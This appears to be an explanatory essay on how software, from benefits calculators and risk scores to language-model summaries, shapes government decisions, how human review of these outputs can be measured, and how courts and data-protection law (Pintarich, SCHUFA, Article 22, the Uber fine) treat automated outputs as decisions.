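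Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, blames the design of the computer system for what happened to the four women, while the court attributed it to the regulations. Meers and the court disagree less than they seem to, because officials designed the regulations with the computer in mind. The software's requirements also influenced the court's reading of the rule and the minister's refusal to change it.

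In October 2020 the government introduced regulations that let the department move a wage payment to a different assessment period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Some claimants had to keep disputing earlier months. In 2023 the Upper Tribunal, in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to remake them.

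### Flags and queues

Some software decides whose case an official looks at, and when, but not the final result. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough staff to investigate 500. A program scores every claim and sends the 500 with the highest scores to investigators, who take six weeks. The office pays the others the next day. The claims ranked 500th and 501st may be almost identical, but the family ranked 500th waits about six weeks longer for its money.

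The investigator who approves the 500th claim can truthfully say that a human decided it, but no human decided to make the family wait or to trust the 501st claim, which may be fraudulent. Because investigators find fraud only in the claims they check, their results can make the scoring seem more accurate than it is.

The priority categories in Australia's aged-care system create a queue of this kind, and Canada uses software to sort visa applications.

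An older American example shows that a human check may help little. In Citron's account of the "No Fly" programme, software compared passengers' names with a list of suspected terrorists. When it found a match, an airline employee or federal official decided whether to pass it to the Terrorist Screening Center, where other officials judged whether the traveller was a threat. Between 2003 and January 2006, more than half of the tens of thousands of matches that reached the centre were cases of mistaken identity.

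The officials could clear a traveller, but by then the traveller could have spent hours being questioned and missed a flight. Clearing someone once did not necessarily prevent another match. An American Airlines pilot told a Senate committee that officials had detained him about 80 times in a single year. The government would not tell people whether they were on the list, because that would help real suspects avoid detection. This is a reasonable concern, but the secrecy left innocent travellers unable to find out what they needed to correct.

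### Records that travel between agencies

In the next route, an agency's computer acts on a record that another organisation made for a different purpose. In the United States, for example, the Federal Parent Locator Service helps collect child support by comparing the states' support orders with a national database of newly hired workers. When it finds a match, it notifies the state, and federal law requires the state to act quickly.

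The system has sometimes identified the wrong person because two people had the same or similar names. In one Californian case, a man and his lawyer needed more than two months to persuade the district attorney's office that he did not owe $206,000. Citron reports that some people never received notice. A court can then rule against them in their absence, and the state can take money from their wages, keep their tax refunds and revoke their driving licences.

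Each agency in such a chain may do what its own rules require. The federal service reports a match but does not order anyone to pay. The state then acts on the match, as the law requires. Checking that the match is the right person may be neither agency's responsibility.

Universal Credit relies on a longer chain. An employer reports wages to HMRC, the tax authority, which passes the figure to the benefits department. If no figure arrives during an assessment period, the regulations treat the person's earnings from that job as nil. The department can use a different figure if it believes the data is wrong or missing because of a failure, but in Johnson's case every figure was accurate. The resulting award can affect a third body's decision. Woods's local council linked her council tax reduction to her Universal Credit, so after a month with two paydays she lost the reduction and her bill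 doubled, although her income had not really changed.

HMRC's guidance might have prevented some of this trouble. It told employers who paid early because of a weekend or holiday to report the normal payday anyway. The Court of Appeal recorded the claimants' argument that they would have avoided the problem if employers had followed this guidance, at least where the contract set the last day of the month as payday. The date a payroll clerk reported could therefore change a family's benefit, although the clerk had no power over benefits and probably did not know about the effect.

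In 2025, British families lost child benefit payments because of travel records. A record that a mother left the country, with no record of her return, could mean that the family emigrated or that it came home by a route the data does not cover. If the agency paying the benefit stops payment before checking, the family has to prove that it never emigrated.

The same technique can help people. American schools match their pupils' names against lists of families on certain benefits and automatically enrol the children who match for free lunches, so their parents need not apply. It makes sense to demand more checking before a computer stops payments, because a mistaken match there may leave a family without money for food, whereas a mistaken match in the school system may give a child a free meal.

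### Rules in a contractor's hands

A public agency may know that its software is wrong and still be unable to change it. When a contractor runs the system, the agency typically has to describe the fault, agree on a change and wait for the contractor to write and test it, while the system keeps producing results. If the agency no longer has staff who understand the code, it must also rely on the contractor to say what is wrong and how much the repair will cost.

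In Texas, a private consortium headed by the consultancy Accenture designed and operated the state's benefits system. A 2007 audit found that the system had reached the wrong result for food stamps in four of six test cases. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but Citron also reports that the system gave benefits to people whose citizenship or residence nobody had verified, contrary to federal and state policy. The legislature then passed a law requiring the system to comply with federal law. Since the system already had to comply, the new law suggests that legislators had little confidence that it would. The state ended Accenture's contract the same year.

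One company's work can also affect many governments. When Citron wrote, 38 states had hired contractors to build and oversee their Medicaid computer systems, 20 of them EDS. EDS also designed California's benefits system, which wrongly denied Medicaid to foster children. Government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to bid lower, according to earlier research that Escher and colleagues cite. An agency that accepts the cheapest bid may find errors only after they have affected claimants.

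Wrong rules can go uncorrected for a long time even when a government maintains them itself. Colorado's own programmers maintained its decision tables, yet the cancer rule stayed in place for almost two years after the newspaper report. To correct rules quickly, an agency needs people who can find a wrong rule and who have the time and authority to replace it.

In 2024 a federal court ruled against Tennessee over how it decided who could keep Medicaid. The case concerned an eligibility system that Deloitte had built, but the people who had lost coverage sued the state, not the company. If a contractor maintains the software, a court's order that a state follow the law takes effect only when the contractor changes the code or officials work around it.

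### Summaries and drafts

Language models are another route, because they can influence a decision without calculating or recommending anything. Britain's Home Office has used one to summarise asylum interviews, and Nevada has turned to one to draft decisions in unemployment appeals. In both cases an official is supposed to make the final decision.

A summary matters because of what it leaves out, such as the wheelchair in the invented rent scheme. A false statement might make the clerk suspicious by conflicting with something else in the file, but an omission gives her no such warning. She would have to read the file to discover it, and the summary was meant to save her that work.

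A draft decision goes further by supplying a result, a selection of facts and a set of reasons. If the clerk agrees, she can sign it in a minute. If she disagrees, she has to find the relevant evidence and write her own reasons, perhaps with forty other cases waiting. She may therefore sign it even if she isn't convinced the result is right, because any other result would take more work.

The bankruptcy experiment offers some indirect evidence that a shorter document can replace a fuller one. The law students in the mixed teams often wrote outlines or flowcharts for their partners to code. Escher and colleagues found that the programmers treated these as the authority on what the program should do, even when the law student tried to correct them aloud. One student noticed that the program skipped a question. Her partner replied that any problem must lie in the written questions, and the team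 left the program as it was. An asylum official works in a very different setting, but could also come to treat the summary as if it were the whole case.

Some agencies have gone beyond summaries. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, writes that understaffed American state agencies are experimenting with AI to run benefits. One says that its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. That would help people waiting for money. But if the system learned the rules from past decisions, it could also have learned past mistakes. A model trained on Colorado's decisions from 2005 might have learned to require an income test for women with cancer, and that rule would not be written in a decision table where someone could find it.

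Official use of AI is growing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The total covers far more than individual decisions, so it does not show how often a model summarises a citizen's file.

Caputo is hopeful about language models, which could explain technical material in plain terms and let courts search enormous records cheaply. This might expose assumptions that officials now bury in paperwork, and it could help a tenant whose lawyer has no time to read a long file. It would help less if the official, the lawyer and the judge all relied on summaries from similar models, because all three summaries could omit the same fact. Caputo also proposes that agencies record which version of a model they used, and that some updates should require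 a new legal procedure. This makes sense because a new version may select different facts from the same file, even though no one has changed a rule.

### Why agencies do not say so

When agencies say that software only recommends results, it is hard to see that the software has come to decide them. The benefits systems in Colorado, Texas and California only made recommendations, but Citron points out that the caseworkers who reviewed them missed vast numbers of errors. She attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. That is plausible, though workload and fear of reprimand could produce the same pattern.

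Decisions may also pass to software too slowly for anybody to notice, without anyone having to sign a document that hands them over. Florida cut its benefits department's workforce by 43 per cent after automating, and Texas expected to cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years. Managers could describe each cut as a saving, but the people who leave may be the ones who knew the rules well enough to challenge the computer's results, and their replacements may learn only how to enter data.

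Agencies may also have a legal reason for not saying that software decides. Huggins writes that Australian courts have treated a human mental process as a criterion of a valid decision. If a statute names an official and does not mention software, an agency that admits the computer decides may give every unhappy applicant a ground for appeal, so it is safer to print the official's name on the letter. Where the law openly provides for automation, governments can be frank about it. In Johnson's case, the British government stressed to the court that a computer calculated the awards, because this helped its argument.

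Many agencies may not know that their software has changed the law. In the bankruptcy experiment, 13 of the 15 programs gave incomplete or wrong advice, but most participants had not noticed the errors and said they would put their program on a website that gives legal advice to the public. An agency whose programmers are equally confident would have no reason to tell anyone about such a change.

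## How can one tell whether the official or the software decided?

A signature on a decision letter looks the same whether the official studied the case or only clicked "accept". To find out which happened, someone has to compare the software's output with what officials then did. There are three ways to measure this.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the output. Any system that stores both can calculate it. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that officials correct. It is harder to obtain because someone must establish independently which outputs were wrong. The counterfactual effect is how much the decision changes when the output changes and the rest of the case stays the same.

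The counterfactual effect comes closest to measuring effective authority. In the invented rent scheme, a researcher could give a group of clerks copies of the same tenant's file, with 360 on half of the screens and 310 on the other half, and then calculate:

effect = (average award when the screen shows 360 − average award when it shows 310) / (360 − 310)

If the clerks copy the figure on the screen, the effect is 50 divided by 50, or 1. If they work out the award for themselves, both groups have the same average and the effect is 0. Average awards of 375 and 360 would give 15 divided by 50, or 0.3, so the clerks mostly decide for themselves, but the figure on the screen still shifts their awards towards it.

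It would be wrong to show officials deliberately false figures on live claims, since some tenants would get awards based on them. Researchers can use old files instead, or look for real cases in which an accident changed the output. An agency can also ask officials to record their own decision in a sample of cases before they see the output, then count how often they change it afterwards.

An agency that buys software to improve decisions wants some decisions to change, so a large effect is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when officials also fail to correct the software's errors.

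### Why 98 per cent agreement proves little

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and officials override 20 outputs, 10 wrong and 10 right. The agreement rate is 980/1,000, or 98 per cent, and the correction rate is 10/50, or 20 per cent. If each override turns a wrong result into a right one or the reverse, the final number of wrong decisions is still 50 (50 − 10 + 10), although 10 of them now affect different people.

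These officials identified wrong outputs much better than chance. One output in 20 was wrong, so 20 random overrides would have hit about one wrong output, and theirs hit ten. Even so, overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong outputs, which is hard to achieve when wrong outputs are rare.

Three offices could report the same agreement rate with very different results:

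| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Agreement rate | Correction rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 0 | 98% | 40% | 30 |
| Office B | 10 | 10 | 98% | 20% | 50 |
| Office C | 0 | 20 | 98% | 0% | 70 |

If 5 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95 per cent of the time, while one who approved everything without opening a file would agree 100 per cent of the time. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, the perfect reviewer would agree 99.5 per cent of the time, and the two reviewers would be almost impossible to tell apart. Where an agency forbids overrides, as in Australian home care, the agreement rate shows only whether staff obey the rule.

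The final count has a weakness too, because it treats all errors as equal. If Office B's officials restored ten families' rent but underpaid ten others by a few pounds, their review was worthwhile, even though the number of errors stayed at 50.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to divide all unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the software scored answers to 24 questions, each worth up to 8 points, and that a higher total meant a person seemed harder to employ. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. Every woman received one point for being a woman, so a man with 59 points stayed in the second profile while a woman with otherwise identical answers fell into the third.

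That point could matter a great deal. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. The 300,000 to 400,000 people a year in the third could in practice get very little of it, although they kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

The ministry had intended the profile as advice, and clerks could override it. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. In the government's own evaluation, however, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The low override rate was therefore compatible with widespread doubt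 about the profile.

The rate could also hide human influence. Clerks had to match a person's account of what kept them out of work to one of 22 set options. A clerk who wanted to get someone into training could pick an option that carried fewer points and then accept the result. The records would show that the clerk agreed with the software, even though the clerk had influenced the score. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer made the final decision in many areas, that elsewhere it was one part of a broader diagnosis, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. A single national rate does not show these differences between offices.

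Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system for profiling unemployed people ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system because the government, not parliament, had decided what data it would use. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* reports that profiling ended in June 2019 and describes how it had gradually become routine.

### Staff who corrected bad scores

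A software fault in Pennsylvania's Allegheny Family Screening Tool produced better evidence on this question than most planned studies. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 for hotline workers, who decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros for facts about a family, so the score workers saw was sometimes wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what workers did.

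Workers did not follow the screen blindly, since they treated families with the same displayed score differently. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low to investigation, but only around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right. After visiting the investigated families, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been too low, against 15 per cent of the rest.

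Another comparison comes close to measuring the counterfactual effect. It covers only families whose correct score would have put them in the highest-risk group, where a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation. Workers investigated these families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The tool still had some influence, since the investigation rate in this group rose from 58 per cent before its introduction to 71 per cent afterwards.

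The workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the families whom the screen placed in the highest-risk group by mistake, a little less than the 66 per cent they investigated in that group as a whole.

The study has limits. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have produced, and the model itself can be wrong about a family. Most of the errors were small. They also did not occur at random, so the affected families may have differed from the others in ways that workers noticed. However, the study examined real decisions about children, which a laboratory experiment cannot reproduce.

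### What experiments found

In an experiment, researchers can control the software's advice and see how people's choices change. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers under time pressure and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted performance from personal details. Then they recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking, showed each of them 12 pairs of the earlier participants as applicants, and asked them to choose one from each pair. They paid the professionals according to how well a chosen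 applicant had done.

One group of professionals chose between applicants without AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals knew which kind they had, but were equally likely to follow either. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI's grades. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

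Yet the advice changed who was chosen. Professionals who chose alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. An auditor who looked only at the low agreement rate might have concluded that the AI hardly mattered. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination. However, the participants were not public officials, and only a few euros depended on their choices.

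The study by Gaudeul and colleagues builds on research into when people accept advice, including an experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the experiment provided no evidence of automation bias. But whichever source they believed it came from, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern again.

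Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers might well reject a foolish recommendation, but they would be much less likely to notice an error that confirmed what they already thought. If the system had learned from past police work, it and the officers might often make the same errors.

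Training may make people less likely to follow incorrect advice from software, but not less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets did not seem to do better than the public at avoiding this mistake. Comparisons of how often people make the two mistakes depend on how often the advice is right, because people can reject correct advice only when they receive it.

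Most of this research tested systems that produce a score, a grade or a recommendation. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that conclusions about one type of system may not hold for another, and found in their review that 41 per cent of papers drew broader conclusions than the system they studied supported. This matters when officials use language models, because a summary of an asylum interview gives them no result to agree with or override. Researchers could still measure whether the summary changes decisions. They could give two groups of officials different summaries of the same file, one of which leaves out a scar or a threatening letter, and compare the decisions. If both groups also had the full file, researchers could record how many officials looked at it.

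### Can a human check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a person to check the software can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

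Green first contends that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing, but often to detain people whom the tool would release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Agencies also ask staff to spot mistakes made by software that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

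Green concludes from this that a required human check gives false reassurance. It lets an agency adopt a faulty system that the public would otherwise have rejected, then blame the person who did the check when the system fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

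A Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, shows how confused the reasoning can become. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. In effect, the court approved of the score only if it changed no sentences. Green points out that such a score is useless, because a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

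Green also doubts that override counts prove a process is sound. Some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the official agrees with the system too often, a legal test that has its own problems. Green says that an agency that expects staff to override a system frequently should repair it or stop using it. The worked example supports this doubt, since Office C would meet a target of 20 overrides but leave 20 more people with wrong decisions than if its staff had never overridden the system.

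The Allegheny study is the most direct reply. Green cites it, but contrasts it with research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw the opposite practical lesson, that because faults are always possible, designers should make staff better able to catch them. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Green does not propose letting software decide alone. The hotline workers show that people can catch errors, and Green wants agencies to test whether their own staff will, rather than assume it, before they adopt a system.

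Which overrides count as bad is also open to question, because much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, and a decision usually involves more than a prediction. As De-Arteaga and colleagues observe, a hotline worker must also consider what the caller said and whether someone has recently investigated the family, so a worker who trusts a risk score may still have good reason to depart from it. Green replies that people give too much weight to whatever the tool highlights, and that designers should add any factor the tool ignores. That advice is sound when the missing factor is common, but designers cannot foresee every factor, and some tenants will always need an official who notices something the tool leaves out, such as a wheelchair.

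Green's last argument is that even excellent oversight would make an unjust system harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to its errors. This is harder to accept than the earlier arguments. It may be true of facial recognition or predictive policing, which some people reject however accurate they are, but it is no reason to leave a benefits claimant with a worse review in the meantime.

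### What an official needs in order to disagree

An official's review is real only if she has the time, information and competence to reach her own view, the power to change the result, and no reason to fear changing it. Agencies may take some of this for granted. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, examines common assumptions about such oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system.

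Time is the simplest condition to check. An official who must finish 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, including the letter. If reading a typical file takes 20 minutes, she cannot review the cases properly, however well she is trained or however often she is told to be careful, and the agency's own staffing figures will prove it. Lack of time was also the main reason Polish clerks did not change the profiles.

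The official needs information from somewhere other than the output. Allegheny's workers heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the facts the score had missed. An explanation of the score is a poor substitute. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that in Allegheny, a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the original records.

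Competence means being able to decide the case without the software. The Allegheny workers had learned their job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Skills tend to fade without practice, so the quality of a department's reviewers may decline over ten years even if its rules stay the same. Officials might lose skill more slowly if they record their own view before seeing the output, and Green reports that this can improve joint decisions. Officials also need to learn how their earlier decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they lacked such feedback, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

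An official decides only if both the software and the rules allow them to change the result. They must also be able to do so without penalty, which is harder to verify because an agency can discourage overrides without forbidding them. Some friction, such as needing a supervisor's signature, is tolerable. Allegheny's workers needed approval to close cases in the highest-risk group, and they still closed about a third of them. Polish clerks expected to suffer consequences for a mistaken override but probably not for a mistaken acceptance, so it was safer for them to agree with the software.

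An agency can meet all of these conditions and its officials may still review outputs poorly. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the relevant facts, complete freedom to choose and a financial incentive to choose well, yet they earned no more with the AI than without it. To test its own officials, an agency could slip a few old cases with known errors into their ordinary work, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they change to wrong ones.

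## When does the law treat an output as a decision?

Courts and legislatures rely on yes-or-no tests, such as whether an official reached a conclusion or whether a decision was "solely" automated. They seldom measure how far software settles outcomes, although researchers can. If a case doesn't meet the test, the person affected may have no right to ask a human to look at it, or a letter from the government may have no legal effect.

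### A letter without a decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which the law allows in some circumstances. An officer in Hobart discussed the request with both men and then typed details into a computer template. On 8 December the system sent Pintarich a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January and described this "payout figure" as including interest.

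Taken at face value, the letter meant that the office had given up about $318,000. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed what he needed and paid on time. But in May 2015 the office refused to cancel the rest of the interest, and it later told him it had sent the letter in error. In 2016 it cancelled a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel interest in December 2014 and could not use it again.

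The officer testified that he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He had not read the letter and did not know it would mention interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than $75,000. The tax office later explained that the system had not let him view or change the letter before it went out, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required ATO speaks on correspondence error*.

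In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one. Two still ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses the conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but nobody in the office had reached a conclusion about the interest.

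The majority took this test from a 1999 refugee case, in which a tribunal member had certainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his signed decision became final. They saw no reason not to apply it where nobody had made up their mind. They accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought a computer-generated letter would rarely differ from what the officer intended.

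Justice Kerr dissented. He would have considered whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. If an official dictates a letter, a typist gets it wrong and the official signs it unread, the agency cannot later disown it. Kerr saw no difference when a computer produces the letter. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials and automated systems come to depend on each other, and wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

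Under Kerr's approach, a faulty template could commit the government to giving away money that no official meant to give. But the law already allows an agency, in some circumstances, to treat a decision as legally invalid and make it again. The tax office chose not to argue this, so the judges could not decide the case on that basis. That argument would have required the office to show what was legally wrong with the letter, instead of denying that it had decided anything.

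The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the case had too little prospect of success, according to Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018). Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office has since maintained that the ruling sets no wider principle for automated "intelligent" systems. The case did involve only a template, and the majority said that their test might not suit every issue. But if a decision needs a mental process, a system that works without any official may never make one. Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making* raises this possibility and notes that a statute authorising the automation would remove it. Huggins treats the case as evidence of a gap between how the law understands a decision and how agencies now work.

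The test is also hard to apply to the clerk in the invented rent scheme, who signs whatever amount the program produces. The trial judge in Pintarich's case thought that a decision required "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis". Read strictly, that phrase means the clerk has decided none of her forty thousand cases and every tenant's award is in doubt, a result that few courts would accept. On the majority's looser wording, she probably concludes each time that the tenant should get the amount on the screen, so her letters are valid decisions and the law attributes them to her. A court applying the test can identify cases that nobody thought about, but not cases in which the official's thinking made no difference.

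A tenant could not easily challenge the program's output directly either. Under Australia's main judicial review statute, a decision generally has to be "final or operative and determinative" to be reviewable. Conclusions reached on the way to a decision do not usually qualify, and the amount on the screen is one of these until the clerk signs.

### A score that counted as a decision

Under European data protection law, whether an output counts as a decision depends more on its effect on the person than on the official's state of mind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law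 authorises them and provides safeguards. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this restriction to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing.

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete some that she believed was wrong. It told her that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The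 data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU court.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU read "decision" broadly because the GDPR does not define the word and Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects. Nobody disputed that a computer produced the credit score. Whether the score significantly affected the loan applicant depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that the score plays a "determining role", producing the score is itself an automated decision.

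They were also concerned about a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could have demanded this information only from the bank, which generally does not have it. SCHUFA had it but would have had no duty to provide it. Companies could then have avoided Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal.

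This reasoning comes closer to effective authority than the Australian test does, but the evidence behind it is inconclusive. Suppose 100 applicants have low scores and the bank refuses 98 of them. If the bank's own records would have led it to refuse 95 of the 100 anyway, the score changed only three outcomes. To distinguish that bank from one that looks only at the score, the woman would have had to know how many outcomes the score changed, and she was in no position to measure that.

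### How far the SCHUFA ruling reaches public bodies

The GDPR applies to public bodies as well as companies. According to Verfassungsblog, the ruling is likely to matter wherever one organisation, public or private, uses another's score. Suppose a tax authority scores households for fraud risk, and a town council stops housing benefit for nearly every household with a high score. The tax authority has then probably made a decision under Article 22, even though it does not handle housing benefit and may not know what the council does.

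That example also shows a practical problem that Verfassungsblog describes for credit scores. The same score can be a decision when one customer relies on it entirely but not when another treats it as one factor among many. The organisation that produces the score has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it does not yet know how anyone will use the result. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit score as a decision. A similar rule for public bodies would be simpler to follow, but it would also cover scores that officials hardly look at.

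The ruling is less certain to apply when a single agency both calculates the score and acts on it, as many benefits offices do. The gap that worried the judges does not arise there, because the agency that sends the refusal also has the information about how the score is calculated. A score that nearly always leads to a refusal still plays a determining role, so the rest of the reasoning fits. But an agency could argue that the judges read "decision" broadly only because three parties were involved, and that there is no reason to do so with two.

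Public bodies can also use an exception that may not be open to SCHUFA's customers. A legislature can authorise automated decisions if it adds safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Governments may therefore respond to the ruling more often by passing such laws than by stopping the use of scores.

### Token reviewers

An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 can add a person to the process and argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which, Rijo reports, required meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

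In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's regulators, published a summary in October. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. The investigation began after complaints from 171 French drivers.

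The fine does not show how much human review is enough, because the Dutch authority based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. Uber disputes part of this finding and has appealed. It says it never automated permanent closures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. If the courts accept that someone looked at some of the closures, they may have to decide whether that person had a real part in the decision.

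Some European guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. This is a poor legal test, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system also agrees nearly every time. An agency could pass it by telling staff to override a few outputs every week, whether or not those outputs were wrong.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026, make it clearer that a token signature does not count as meaningful involvement. But they also mean that a person gains less by proving that a decision was solely automated. Article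 22 of the EU's GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the British law permits them with safeguards, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health records.

The Act does not say how long a reviewer must spend or what she must read. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful. This could give agencies and claimants a firmer rule, but the government's own departments run many of the systems it would cover.

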